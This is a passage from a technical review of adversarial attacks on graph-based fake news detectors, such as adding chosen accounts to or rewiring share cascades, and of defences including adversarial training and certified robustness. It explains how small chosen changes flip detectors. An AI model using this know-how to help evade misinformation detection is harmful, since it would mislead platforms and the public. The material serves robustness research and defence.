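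On CLUSTER, attacks computed on one model worked about as well on the others. Foth and colleagues suggest that the task is so simple that every attack makes the same kind of change. If so, the results show that the gradient attacks can find an obvious weak point, but they are weaker evidence of weaknesses specific to one architecture.

They also attacked single nodes and compared the results with Nettack, an older attack that plans its changes on a stand-in model. Their attacks were far stronger with 4 or 10 changed links. With 18 or more, their attacks still beat Nettack on GRIT and GPS, but Nettack did well against SAN and Polynormer. This may be because those two models' gradients are less useful once the attack has moved far from the original graph.

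### Changed links on Reddit Threads

On Reddit Threads, where the task is to classify a whole thread from its pattern of replies, accuracy declined in much the same way for all the models compared. Polynormer was left out because it never reached the others' clean accuracy.

The similarity is not very surprising. The nodes have no features, so a model has no other information to use when the links change. The tuned models may also be more alike than their names suggest. SAN's setting for global attention is so low on this dataset that a node's non-neighbours together receive about 0.005% of the weight in each attention operation, so apart from its positional encodings, SAN relies almost entirely on direct neighbours. At the largest budgets, the correct labels may themselves have changed, so even a good model should show some of the shared decline.

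Neither dataset resembles UPFD, where a model can do well using only the accounts' features. The tests do show that global attention gives no general protection against changed links.

### Has anyone rewired news cascades?

Foth and colleagues did not change edges inside news cascades, so their UPFD results don't show how a detector would respond if its input showed user C reposting from user B instead of user A.

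Several other studies change links in news data, most of them in a larger graph. In *Interpretable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Attacking against Graph-based Rumor Detection*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2022) attack one graph of users, messages and comments. The detector, an R-GCN (a GCN with separate weights for each type of link), ranks messages by how suspicious they look. The simulated attacker controls 20% of the authors in the training set, along with their messages, and can only add links between controlled users and controlled messages.

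Their attack, AdRumor-RL, uses reinforcement learning to choose the links. It tries to lower a score that is high when influential rumours rank near the top of the suspicious list:

| Dataset | Links in the graph | Links added | Score before | Score after | Drop with random links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weibo | 16,412 | 80 | 58.7 | 53.2 | 1.6 |
| Twitter | 7,206 | 60 | 63.5 | 36.2 | 2.3 |
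| Pheme | 14,737 | 60 | 45.1 | 34.4 | 1.1 |

The Twitter result is large, given that the attack changed less than 1% of the links. A simple rule that always targets the rumour contributing most to the score achieved about 70% of the full attack's effect on each dataset, so much of the damage comes from picking the right rumours to hide. Lyu and colleagues measured the attack on rumours from the detector's training set, so the results do not show how well the detector would handle new ones.

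Within a single cascade, a new link between a user and a message is a new repost, so this attack is closer to node injection than to rewiring. The same is true of the user-post attack by Zeng and colleagues, who share Zhu and colleagues' objection to rewiring.

The closest work to edge perturbation inside cascades is an interpretability study, *Spectral Analysis of Fake News Propagation* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026). Cai and Zafarani take a real propagation tree and move one leaf at a time to a new parent. Each move replaces one link with another, so the result is still a tree with the same number of nodes. At each step, their program tries every possible move and keeps the one that most increases the classifier's probability of "fake".

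In one example, the tree grew from a depth of 2 to 5 and became lopsided as the probability of "fake" rose. When the researchers instead moved leaves to make a tree broader, the probability rose and fell, then dropped sharply at the last step. They conclude that the classifier responds to the overall configuration of the tree, not to depth or breadth alone.

This shows that rewiring can change a classifier's output, but the classifier was weak. It used only the tree's shape and reached 59.4% accuracy on Weibo22, a set of Chinese social media posts, compared with 47.9% for random guessing. A GCN given the same information reached 48.9%, so it learned almost nothing from the shape. Cai and Zafarani do not report how many classifications changed.

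None of these studies rewires a cascade and then tests a graph transformer on it. The experiment would take little compute, since a 58-node cascade has at most about 3,200 possible leaf moves and a tester could run the detector on every resulting cascade.

### Two swapped columns

Foth and colleagues report detailed results for Graphormer, GRIT and SAN under attacks that add accounts to UPFD cascades, at a budget of 10%. A problem with the GRIT results is that, according to the table, the model classified 98% of the unaltered Politifact cascades correctly but only 84% of the Gossipcop ones.

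Except for GRIT, every model with results in the study did better on Gossipcop than on Politifact. Graphormer scored 92% on Politifact and 98% on Gossipcop, and SAN scored 86% and 98%. Dou and colleagues also found that older networks did better on Gossipcop. If GRIT's true accuracy on Gossipcop were 97%, it would get 42 or fewer stories right in only about one in 9,000 samples of 50.

Random search lowered Graphormer's accuracy by 7 points on Politifact and 36.5 on Gossipcop, and SAN's by 0 and 10.5. The GRIT table shows the opposite pattern, with drops of 22 points on Politifact and 2 on Gossipcop. Its two columns may have been swapped, since exchanging them would make GRIT lose more accuracy on Gossipcop, as the other two models do.

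The columns are therefore probably swapped. The workshop paper prints them in the same order, so the mistake would date from 2024. A swap would affect every GRIT figure from that table, including the earlier ones on node probabilities and the surprisingly high score of 49 out of 50 on Politifact. Running the released model on the unaltered cascades would quickly confirm the swap.

### Added accounts on UPFD

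The next table exchanges GRIT's columns. "Lowest" is the lowest average accuracy under any of the printed attacks, including random search.

| Model | Politifact: unaltered | Random search | Lowest | Gossipcop: unaltered | Random search | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graphormer | 92% | 85% | 66.5% | 98% | 61.5% | 38% |
| GRIT | 84% | 82% | 73.5% | 98% | 76% | 34.5% |
| SAN | 86% | 86% | 77% | 98% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

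On Gossipcop, all three models got 49 of the 50 unaltered stories right. After the attack, Graphormer got 19 right, GRIT about 17 and SAN about 44. Graphormer and GRIT then did worse than random guessing, which is possible because the attack pushes the models towards the wrong answer on each story.

The gaps on Politifact are much smaller. Graphormer lost the most, but it also started highest. Fifty stories are too few to rank the three models' final scores with any confidence.

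The attacks did more damage on Gossipcop, which is odd because a 10% budget adds only about five accounts to an average cascade there, compared with 13 on Politifact. Gossipcop's bigger pool of accounts can't be the whole reason, because random search also did more damage there to all three models, even though it tries about 1,350 accounts per Gossipcop story and about 3,500 per Politifact story.

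The accounts themselves may matter more, since many recur across Gossipcop cascades and a model can learn to recognise them. The attacker's pool includes accounts from the training cascades, whose labels the model was trained on. Adding a few accounts that the model associates with the wrong class could be very effective. Repeating the test with only accounts from other test cascades, excluding any that also occur in training, would show how much this contributes.

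### How one account can flip a verdict

Foth and colleagues report that an attack budget of 2% can halve the accuracy of some transformers. On Gossipcop, that budget amounts to one added account on average.

This does not mean that a typical extra account would do so much harm. Suppose that only a share $q$ of the accounts in the pool would flip a given story. The chance that a search through $N$ randomly drawn accounts includes at least one of them is

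$$1-(1-q)^N$$

If one account in 10,000 would work for an attack, a random search that tries 270 accounts has a 2.7% chance of including one. A search through 45,000 accounts, which is probably about how many PRBCD covers on Gossipcop, has a 99% chance. PRBCD still has to use the gradient to identify that account, but a model that is safe against almost every account can fail when an attacker has enough accounts to choose from.

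The finding is therefore about the worst account in a very large pool. In this example, an adversary who controls only 50 accounts has a 0.5% chance of having one that works.

### Where the GCN stands

In their workshop paper, Foth and colleagues describe the GCN as considerably more robust on the news data than the transformers they tested. Yet GCN was usually the easiest message-passing network to fool in the black-box studies. For example, GAT held up much better than GCN when Zhu and colleagues attacked Politifact cascades. The GCN's advantage over the transformers therefore suggests that these newer designs have a real problem.

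The comparison may still overstate the GCN's robustness. PRBCD could have used larger blocks against the GCN than against the transformers, but Foth and colleagues kept the block size the same so that the models would be comparable. This is a fair comparison under equal searches, but estimating each model's worst case would also require testing the GCN against the strongest attack that is computationally feasible for it.

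GCN is also the only message-passing network they tuned for the news data. They used GAT and GATv2 only on CLUSTER, so the results don't show whether message-passing networks as a group are more robust than transformers. They plot the news results for GCN, GPS and Polynormer as curves without printing the values, so exact comparisons are possible only among the three models in the table. In 2024, they found no consistent pattern among the transformers and did not think the results showed whether transformers or message-passing networks are more robust overall.

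### Is SAN really more robust?

SAN's 87.5% on Gossipcop looks excellent next to 38% and 34.5%. But that figure comes from random search, which did more damage than any of the gradient attacks:

| Attack on SAN, Gossipcop, 10% budget | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Random search | 87.5% ± 1.0 |
| Node probabilities only | 89.5% ± 3.4 |
| Node probabilities and relaxed attention | 91.5% ± 2.5 |
| All relaxations, approximated eigenvectors | 91.5% ± 4.1 |
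| All relaxations, direct gradients through the eigenvectors | 94.0% ± 3.0 |

The differences between the rows are small compared with the spread over seeds, so the exact order means little. No gradient attack did better than random search, so SAN's score may reflect a weak attack rather than robustness.

Foth and colleagues suspect that the approximation of the Laplacian's eigenvectors does not hold well when new nodes join the graph. Cai and Zafarani's work gives this some indirect support. They used the same kind of first-order approximation to estimate how eigenvalues shift when a leaf moves, and it worked well in practice. But a moved leaf still has one link, whereas an added account goes from no links to one, which changes the normalised Laplacian that SAN uses much more. Cai and Zafarani also needed only eigenvalues, which are more stable than eigenvectors.

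The suspicion looks right on Politifact, where turning off the eigenvector gradients strengthened the attack, lowering SAN's accuracy from 83.5% to about 77%. The same step made little or no difference on Gossipcop, where SAN may really be harder to attack.

The CLUSTER results are another hint that the gradient attack is weak against SAN. All three transformers lost between 10 and 11 points under random search, but under the gradient attack SAN lost 22 points and the other two lost 31 and 35. Since random changes hurt the models about equally, SAN's smaller loss under the gradient attack could come from poorer gradients.

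Some evidence also favours SAN. Random search doesn't depend on any relaxation, so it tests the models on equal terms. On Gossipcop, SAN still classified about 44 stories correctly under random search, and Graphormer about 31. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, however the two models' failures overlap ($p$ is at most about 0.015). GRIT's 38 is too close to SAN's result to support the same conclusion. In the workshop paper, attacks transferred from other models also did less damage to SAN than random search did.

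SAN is thus probably less sensitive than Graphormer to the few accounts a random search tries. It is unknown whether SAN would withstand a good search through the whole pool, so 87.5% is only an upper limit.

### Which attacks carry over

Attacks built on Graphormer and GRIT transferred well to other models on some datasets, while attacks built on GPS transferred poorly to Graphormer. On Gossipcop, attacks built on the GCN transferred less well than those built on the transformers, so a tester who uses attacks built on an older message-passing network may overestimate a new transformer's robustness.

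Even attacks transferred from good source models can miss much of a target model's vulnerability. In the workshop paper, random search on Gossipcop did significantly more damage to Graphormer than any transferred attack. At the 10% budget, testing with transferred attacks alone would presumably have put Graphormer's accuracy above 61.5%, but an attack designed for it reduces accuracy to 38%.

The attacks transfer unevenly, so each trained model probably has weaknesses of its own. All the models receive the same BERT features. If certain accounts were misleading in themselves, for example because a sharer of false stories happened to write like a sharer of true ones, those accounts should fool every model and the attacks should transfer in all directions. The attacks on GPS may also have been poor to begin with, which would make them poor against every model.

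### Attention to the new accounts

Global attention is the most obvious suspect for the collapse of Graphormer and GRIT, because every node can use a new account's features within one layer. The softmax makes this worse. If a node's raw score for the new account is higher than its scores for the $n$ existing nodes by $\delta$, and those are all equal, the new account's share of the attention is

$$\frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta}+n}$$

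In a 58-node cascade, an account with an ordinary score ($\delta=0$) gets 1.7% of a node's attention, while one with $\delta=4$ gets 48%. An attacker who can choose among thousands of accounts may find one that gets about half of the attention from many nodes at once. An attacker can't do this to a GCN, because its weights depend only on the number of links and a new account directly affects only the node it attaches to.

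SAN fits this explanation. With its tuned setting on Gossipcop, a node gives all its non-neighbours combined only about 0.4% of its attention, however high their scores are. This protection is incomplete. An account that attaches to the root can take a large share of the attention the root gives its neighbours, then reach the other accounts through the root in the next layer. SAN is also weak evidence for any explanation, because it may only appear robust.

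More direct evidence comes from a different task, finding minimum spanning trees, which are the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect all the nodes of a graph. In *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, Dong and Qin (2026) trained models on this task, including one transformer with random-walk encodings, as in GRIT, and another with a shortest-path bias similar to Graphormer's. Dong and Qin then attached a second graph through a single link, which provably leaves the correct answers for the original links unchanged.

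Attaching 64 nodes to a 64-node graph changed at least one of the random-walk transformer's answers on 53–66% of the graphs it had solved perfectly, depending on the training run. For the path-bias transformer, the figure was 76%. Leaving out the link between the added nodes and the original graph made almost no difference, so the presence of extra nodes was enough to disturb both models. A message-passing network tested on smaller graphs never changed an answer without the link, because no messages could pass between the added nodes and the original graph.

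Dong and Qin also blocked attention between separate parts of the graph without retraining the models. The share of all cases in which the answer changed fell from 76% to 11% for the random-walk transformer and from 84% to 14% for the path-bias transformer. This shows that the extra nodes did harm mainly through attention.

However, these graphs were eight times as large as the ones the models had trained on. When 16 nodes were attached to a graph of 16, the random-walk transformer was more stable, changing its answer in 2.9% of cases compared with 8.3% for the message-passing network. At the budget in the table, an attack adds at most a tenth as many links as the cascade already has, which is closer to the smaller test. But Dong and Qin attached random material, whereas an attacker picks the most harmful accounts. Their experiments establish that global attention can carry the disturbance,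 but not that it explains the ranking on UPFD.

### Pooling, encodings and model size

The tuned models differ in much more than attention. The table gives the number of layers, the width (how many numbers represent each node inside the model) and the pooling method.

| Model | Gossipcop | Politifact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graphormer | 8 layers, width 30, artificial node | 6 layers, width 40, artificial node |
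| GRIT | 6 layers, width 18, sum | 2 layers, width 9, mean |
| SAN | 3 layers, width 80, mean | 3 layers, width 96, sum |
| GPS | 5 layers, width 40, sum | 6 layers, width 32, sum |
| Polynormer | 17 layers, width 48, sum | 4 layers, width 32, sum |
| GCN | 3 layers, width 105, sum | 2 layers, width 473, mean |

GRIT lost 63.5 points on the dataset where it pools by sum and 10.5 on the one where it pools by mean. Sum pooling may explain the larger loss, because a new account adds its whole vector to the summary. But the difference could also come from the datasets, and Graphormer collapsed on Gossipcop without using a sum.

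There is also a mathematical reason for doubt. Suppose the verdict depends only on the sign of a weighted total of the summary, with weights $w$. Then

$$\operatorname{sign}\Big(w\cdot\sum_v h_v\Big)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(w\cdot\frac1n\sum_v h_v\Big)$$

because dividing by a positive number never changes a sign. In this simple case, the same added accounts flip both models. Real detectors can differ because they add a constant or further layers after pooling, and because a sum also reveals the size of the cascade. To find out whether this matters, one would have to train the same model with each kind of pooling on the same data.

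Positional encodings are a less likely cause of the failures on news. The attack on Graphormer and GRIT was just as strong when it used only the gradients from the probability that an account belongs to the cascade. Dong and Qin saw no significant effect at 64 nodes when they computed the random-walk encodings separately for each part of the graph. Encodings probably matter more when the attacker rewires existing nodes, as on CLUSTER.

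Differences in size and tuning are harder to rule out as explanations. On Gossipcop, SAN and the GCN have three wide layers, while Graphormer and GRIT have six or more narrow ones. Their apparent robustness could come from this difference rather than from attention. The contrast is larger on Politifact, where GRIT compresses 768 BERT features into 9 numbers per account and the GCN keeps 473. Foth and colleagues chose these settings for accuracy on unaltered validation data, which is normal practice, but it means that the rows of the table differ in several ways at once.

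The news experiments therefore suggest that encodings are unlikely to explain the results for Graphormer and GRIT, but they do not separate the effect of attention from those of pooling, depth or width. Comparing otherwise identical GPS models with and without global attention would isolate its effect much better. The closest model in the study is a version of GPS that uses GCN layers for message passing, which Foth and colleagues tuned only for CLUSTER.

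## Making detectors harder to fool

Filtering out odd-looking accounts is not a promising defence, since the homophily filter would have removed none of the accounts that Foth and colleagues added. Many other published defences failed against attacks designed specifically for them. The two main remaining options are adversarial training, which exposes the detector to attacked cascades while it learns, and certificates, which prove that no change within a stated budget can alter a verdict.

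### Training on attacked cascades

Ordinary training looks for model weights $\theta$ that give a low loss on the training cascades. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst allowed version of each cascade:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\tilde G_i}\ \mathcal L\big(f_\theta(\tilde G_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's search problem, and its solution changes whenever the model's weights change. Running a full 125-step PRBCD attack before every weight update would make training more than a hundred times slower.

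In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues proposed "free" adversarial training, which needs less computation. It replays each small batch of training examples $k$ times in a row and updates both the attack and the model on every replay, so the attack builds up over $k$ steps. Training makes only $1/k$ as many passes through the data, which keeps the total number of model updates the same.

Foth and colleagues adapt this scheme to graphs. For each batch, their version runs as follows:

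1. Set up an empty attack for the cascades in the batch.
2. Take one PRBCD step on a cascade, using the relaxed model.
3. Draw an ordinary cascade, with whole accounts and links, from the resulting probabilities.
4. Compute the gradient of the training loss on that drawn cascade.
5. Do the same for the other cascades in the batch, average the gradients and update the model's weights.
6. Replay the batch from step 2, keeping the attack found so far, until it has run $k$ times.

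Suppose the five-account cascade is in the batch and its story is fake. In an early replay, account Z pushes the verdict towards "real", so the attack raises Z's probability. The drawn cascade may then include Z below D, and the weight update makes the model slightly more likely to classify the story as "fake" even with Z present. Z is then less useful to the attacker in the next replay, and another account may gain probability instead.

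The original scheme computes the gradients for the attack and the model in one shared pass. Foth and colleagues use two passes because the attack and the training often use different losses, and because the attack needs fractional links, while they want the model to learn only from cascades that could occur. The model trains on the original cascade only when the draw adds nothing, so a tester should check that clean accuracy has not dropped.

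The training attack is also much weaker than the test attack unless $k$ is large, because it restarts with every batch. Good results against the test attack would therefore mean that the model had learned something more general than how to resist a few PRBCD steps.

### What the training costs

According to Foth and colleagues, adversarial training needs at least $2|\mathcal B|$ times as many model evaluations as normal training, where $|\mathcal B|$ is the number of graphs in a batch. The factor of 2 comes from the separate passes for the attack and the model. The factor of $|\mathcal B|$ arises because their program processes graphs one at a time, whereas normal training processes the whole batch together. A batch of 16 cascades therefore needs at least 32 evaluations instead of one.

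Part of this comes from lost parallelism rather than extra arithmetic, since evaluating a batch of 16 already does the work of 16 small evaluations. But the attack passes can be far larger than normal ones, because each must also process the candidate accounts.

Adversarial training also has to recompute positional encodings at every step, and these are among the most computationally demanding parts of many graph transformers. Normal training needs only one set per cascade, or about 1,093 sets for Gossipcop. Adversarial training needs one set for the relaxed graph and one for the drawn graph, or about 2,186 sets for every replay of the full training set. These computations are also hard to run in parallel. A GCN doesn't need them because it has no positional encodings.

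All this is feasible on UPFD because the training sets are small, but it would be much harder for a platform that retrains on millions of cascades.

### Graphormer overtakes the GCN

Foth and colleagues adversarially trained Graphormer and a GCN on two news datasets, Politifact and Gossipcop, then attacked them with added accounts. With normal training, Graphormer was one of the most fragile models they tested, and the GCN was considerably more robust. Adversarial training made Graphormer much more robust but helped the GCN little, so Graphormer ended up well ahead. The pattern was the same on both datasets.

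These accuracies appear only as plotted curves, so the exact size of the lead is hard to determine. The lead appears on two datasets, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but two training runs with one architecture are still not much evidence.

I would be more confident in a result that also held up against other kinds of attack.

A model trained against PRBCD could learn to give PRBCD poor gradients without becoming much harder to fool. Random search and attacks transferred from a normally trained Graphormer would help rule this out, because neither depends on the new model's gradients. Keeping accounts from test cascades out of the pool used in training would also be a useful precaution, because the model might otherwise learn to recognise the accounts that the test attack adds.

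### Why learned attention might help

Foth and colleagues attribute the difference to the transformer's flexibility. It can learn how much attention to give each account, whereas a GCN's weights depend only on how many links the accounts have.

Before adversarial training, this freedom works in the attacker's favour, because a new account with a high score can take about half of a node's attention. If training instead pushes the account's score 4 points below the others in a 58-node cascade, its share falls to

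$$\frac{e^{-4}}{e^{-4}+58}\approx 0.03\%$$

The attention score depends on both nodes, so the model could in principle give less weight to an account that does not fit the rest of the audience while still using the others. A GCN can learn to give certain features less weight, but it does so for genuine sharers too.

Foth and colleagues find support for this in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) by Gosch, Geisler and colleagues. That study attributes the limited success of adversarial training on ordinary message-passing networks to their inability to adjust how they pass messages. Making the graph filter learnable improved the results considerably. A graph filter determines how much a node takes from its surroundings at each distance, and a common form is

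$$H'=\sum_{k=0}^{K} c_k\,\hat A^{k}XW$$

where $\hat A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix. A GCN layer uses only $\hat A$ itself. With learnable coefficients $c_k$, the network can rely less on direct neighbours if an attacker keeps tampering with them.

This supports the general idea that flexibility helps, but a learnable filter is flexible in a different way from attention. Its coefficients $c_k$ are the same for every node, so it cannot single out one suspicious account as attention can. The 2023 study also concerns changed links, and it shares several authors with the work on transformers, so its support is not fully independent.

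Other differences between Graphormer and the GCN could matter just as much. Graphormer has more layers, and it bases its prediction on an artificial node, so attention also determines how much each account contributes to the final summary. A GCN with attention only in the pooling step might gain much of the same benefit.

Adversarially training a GAT would separate the effect of learned weights from that of global attention, because a GAT learns its weights but applies them only to direct neighbours. Training GRIT, SAN, GPS and Polynormer the same way would show whether the gain extends to other transformers. SAN would be especially informative because it gives almost all its attention to neighbours on these datasets.

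### Transformers that filter out noisy accounts

Some graph transformers for fake news detection have something like a defence built in. *Propagation Structure-Aware Graph Transformer for Robust and Interpretable Fake News Detection* (2024) introduces one called PSGT. It is based on the observation that many users who share a story provide no useful information about it to a detector. Its attention mechanism is designed to weaken or remove the connections among these users.

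The method relies on the information bottleneck, a principle for deciding what a model should keep from its input. In its general form, the model learns a summary $Z$ of the input $X$ that minimises

$$-\,I(Z;Y)+\beta\, I(Z;X)$$

Here $Y$ is the label, and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards a summary that predicts the label, and the second penalises it for keeping anything else. A larger $\beta$ means stricter filtering. PSGT also has a positional encoding of each user's depth in the cascade and the distances between users.

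Its successor, NEGT, keeps the same overall design. *Noise-Filtering Enhanced Graph Transformer for Robust Fake News Detection* (2026) describes an information bottleneck with added noise inside the attention mechanism and reports better accuracy, noise robustness and interpretability than existing methods on several benchmarks.

Both titles use the word "robust", but the abstracts explain it in terms of irrelevant users and noise, and neither mentions an attacker or an adaptive attack. Noise is a much easier test, so a detector can do very well under heavy noise and still fail badly against an adversary. When Zhu and colleagues tested UPFD detectors on Gossipcop, random accounts did almost no harm, while the same number of chosen accounts made the detectors misclassify most fake stories.

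The filter might even keep the most harmful accounts. It is meant to remove users who are irrelevant to the label, but an attacker who wants a fake story to pass would add users whose histories point strongly towards "real". A filter trained on clean data could classify these accounts as highly relevant. Adversarial training might correct this by teaching the filter to identify which apparently useful accounts are misleading.

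An adaptive attack on these models could largely reuse existing relaxations. Graphormer's interpolation should work for whole-number depths and distances, and node probabilities can control how much attention a partly present account receives. If the filter removes a connection completely, the tester would also need a smooth version of that step, because otherwise the gradient would vanish for every connection the filter cuts.

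### Retraining on SI2AF's attacks

Zeng and colleagues try a simpler form of adversarial training on their graph of users and posts. Once SI2AF's agents have learned to attack, the researchers run them on every target story and add the resulting shares to the graph. They then train the detector further on this altered graph. Unlike free adversarial training, this procedure does not update the attack while the detector learns.

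The table shows the average probability of "fake" that the retrained detectors gave to fake Gossipcop stories. SGA is an older attack for large graphs.

| Attack | GAT | GCN | GraphSAGE | BiGCN | GCAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93.1% | 90.4% | 91.8% | 83.9% | 87.3% |
| SGA | 76.3% | 64.1% | 75.4% | 62.8% | 71.6% |
| GAFSI (Zhu and colleagues) | 72.9% | 68.3% | 65.3% | 65.1% | 60.7% |
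| Wang and colleagues | 63.0% | 68.4% | 70.9% | 61.4% | 58.2% |
| SI2AF | 56.4% | 60.5% | 61.8% | 53.7% | 56.2% |

Zeng and colleagues report a 41.54% improvement in robustness, meaning that attacks lowered the predicted probability by 41.54% less, on average, than they did before retraining. The figure does not measure accuracy. SI2AF still lowers the predicted probability by 30 to 37 percentage points, and it remains the most damaging attack on all five detectors even though they were retrained on its output.

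An average above 50% is also a poor guide to how many stories a detector still classifies correctly. GAT's average of 56.4% could mean that it gave the correct label a probability of 56.4% for every story and got them all right, or that it was always completely certain and got 43.6% of them wrong. Attack success rates after retraining would settle this, and Zeng and colleagues already report such rates for the original detectors.

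The training loss is defined over all the posts in the graph. A stricter experiment would retrain the detector on one set of stories, test it on another, and let SI2AF's agents learn again against the new detector. An attacker who notices that a method has stopped working would presumably try to adapt it.

### Certificates from random deletion

A detector that does better against known attacks may still fail against a stronger one. A robustness certificate guarantees that no attack within a stated budget can change the detector's prediction, even if the attacker knows everything about the model. However, the guarantee usually applies to a modified detector, which classifies many incomplete versions of the input and takes a vote.

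Randomised smoothing creates those versions randomly. In *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024) delete nodes and links at random, classify what remains, repeat this many times, and take the majority vote. An added node can affect the target only if a complete path between them survives the deletions. The researchers bound how often that happens, which limits how far the vote can shift. If the largest possible shift is less than half the winning class's lead, the prediction is safe.

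Their certificate is for classifying single nodes with a message-passing network, but the basic argument carries over to a whole cascade. Suppose the program always keeps the story and deletes each account with probability $q$. If an attacker adds $m$ accounts and leaves the original links alone, all $m$ disappear with probability $q^m$. What remains is then exactly what random deletion could have produced from the original cascade. If the detector answers "fake" on a share $p$ of the thinned original cascades, its share on the attacked one is at least $q^m p$. With two classes, the verdict is certain to survive as long as

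$$q^{m}\,p>\tfrac12$$

The next table applies this to an average Gossipcop cascade with 57 accounts, assuming that $p$ is 95%.

| Chance of deleting each account | Accounts left on average | Added accounts certified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 28.5 | 0 |
| 80% | 11.4 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.7 | 6 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 12 |

To protect against a 10% budget, which is five accounts, the detector would have to work from about six sharers at a time. $p$ would probably fall as more accounts disappear, so the last rows are optimistic. The argument does not depend on what happens inside the detector, so it would also apply to a graph transformer.

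The share $p$ is estimated from random samples, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) compares its own method with a smoothing method that used 50,000 samples to keep that chance at 1%. The smoothing method took 1,658 seconds to certify the Cora-ML citation network, while the paper's own method took about 7 seconds.

Lai and colleagues also show how to certify many nodes together. On the Citeseer citation network, with added nodes equal to 5% of the graph, this raised the share of certified nodes from 0% to 81.2%. This works because one altered graph has to mislead the model about all the target nodes at once. It would not help with cascades, where an attacker can alter each story's graph separately.

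### Certificates from splitting and voting

GNNCert, published by Xia, Yang and colleagues in 2024, divides a graph into parts in a fixed way, classifies each part and takes a majority vote. The fixed split avoids the uncertainty of random samples. GNNCert covers changes to links and node features, but not added nodes. Li and Wang's AGNNCert extends the idea to added nodes.

They offer two ways to divide the graph, by assigning either each link or each node to a part. Both use a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns a node's number into a seemingly random one, so an existing node or link always ends up in the same part. When they divide the nodes for graph classification, each part keeps only its own nodes and the links among them, so one added account changes at most one vote, however many links it has.

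If the winning class $a$ has $c_a$ votes and the runner-up $b$ has $c_b$, the verdict can withstand

$$M=\left\lfloor\frac{c_a-c_b-\mathbf 1[a>b]}{2}\right\rfloor$$

changed votes. The division by 2 is there because each changed vote can take one from the winner and give one to the runner-up. The term $\mathbf 1[a>b]$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a program divides the 57 accounts of a Gossipcop cascade into 15 groups of about four accounts each, and 12 groups vote "fake" and 3 vote "real". Then $M=4$. An attacker who adds four accounts can at best change the vote to 8–7, so "fake" still wins, but a fifth account could make it 7–8.

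Certified accuracy at budget $m$ is the share of test graphs that the detector classifies correctly and for which $M$ is at least $m$. With five stories and 15 groups each, the calculation might look like this:

| Votes for the right answer | Votes for the wrong answer | Added accounts certified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 0 | 7 |
| 12 | 3 | 4 |
| 9 | 6 | 1 |
| 8 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 9 | already wrong |

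Clean accuracy is 80%. Certified accuracy is 60% for one added account, 40% for two to four, and 20% for five to seven. The story with an 8–7 vote may well survive many real attacks, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

### What the voting certificates achieve

Li and Wang tested AGNNCert on four graph classification datasets, two of molecules and two of proteins. They report a certified accuracy of about 60% at a budget of 10. When they divide the links, the budget is 10 changed links, including any that come with added nodes. When they divide the nodes, the budget is 10 changed links and added nodes in total, and each added node may have any number of links.

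The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that always gives the same answer is certified at every budget. All four datasets have two classes, so a model that always names the more common one is right at least half the time, and a useful certificate has to beat that by a clear margin.

Accuracy on clean graphs drops only slightly. With GCN as the underlying model, it stayed at 75% on the PROTEINS dataset and fell from 71% to 65% or 66% on MUTAG. Training on the parts as well as the whole graphs improved the certificates, because the votes are based on the model's predictions for the parts. The main drawback is time, which grows with the number of parts. On a dataset of program code with 30 parts, testing took 65 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds for an ordinary GCN.

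AGNNCert did better than GNNCert when an attacker could change both links and features. On the PROTEINS dataset, it certified predictions against up to 15 changes, while GNNCert managed up to seven. GNNCert divides the links and features separately and combines every pair of parts, which leaves each vote with much less information. GNNCert and the link-dividing version of AGNNCert give the same guarantee when only links are changed, because they produce identical parts.

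### Could they protect a graph transformer?

Li and Wang used GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT in their tests, and Lai and colleagues' certificate is for message-passing networks. Neither study applies a certificate to a graph transformer or to news cascades.

The link-dividing version of AGNNCert would not work for a transformer as it stands. Every part contains all the nodes, and an added account has no links in most parts. Li and Wang's proof assumes that an isolated node cannot influence other nodes through message passing. Global attention breaks this assumption, and Dong and Qin's experiments showed that unlinked nodes can change a transformer's answers. Pooling is a problem even for a GCN, since a mean over all nodes includes the isolated ones. Removing isolated nodes from each part before classifying it would solve both problems.

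Dividing the nodes into parts is enough to handle attacks that add accounts, because each added account appears in only one part. The guarantee then holds for any classifier, including Graphormer. For cascades, a developer would also want to copy the story into every part, since otherwise only one part would contain the news text. The copies do not weaken the guarantee, because an attacker who adds accounts cannot change the story.

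Cascade size is a tougher limit. With 15 groups, the vote must be at least 13–2 to survive five added accounts, and each group has only about four sharers. Politifact's 10% budget of 13 accounts needs at least 27 groups even if they all agree, which leaves about five sharers per group. More groups raise the possible guarantee but make each vote less reliable. Karn and Jensen's results suggest that a detector can do well on Gossipcop without most of the structure. That is some reason for optimism, though accuracy with only four sharers would need a separate test, which would be easy to run.

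A classifier that reads only the news text is again a hard baseline to beat, since its certified accuracy equals its clean accuracy at every budget, about 76% on Politifact and 86% on Gossipcop. A voting detector is worth using only if its certified accuracy exceeds these figures at the budgets that matter to the operator.

### When the training data are suspect

AGNNCert assumes that nobody tampered with the model during training. Li and Wang warn that a poisoned model may have smaller voting margins and so weaker guarantees. This matters for operators who keep retraining on recent cascades.

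*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) applies the voting idea to this threat. Its method, PGNNCert, splits every training graph into parts and trains a separate classifier on each set of parts, so a changed link in a training graph affects only one classifier. If the attacker can change only a limited number of links, the majority vote on a new graph stays the same. For UPFD, the amount of data would again be a problem, since each classifier would have to learn from small fragments of an already small training set.
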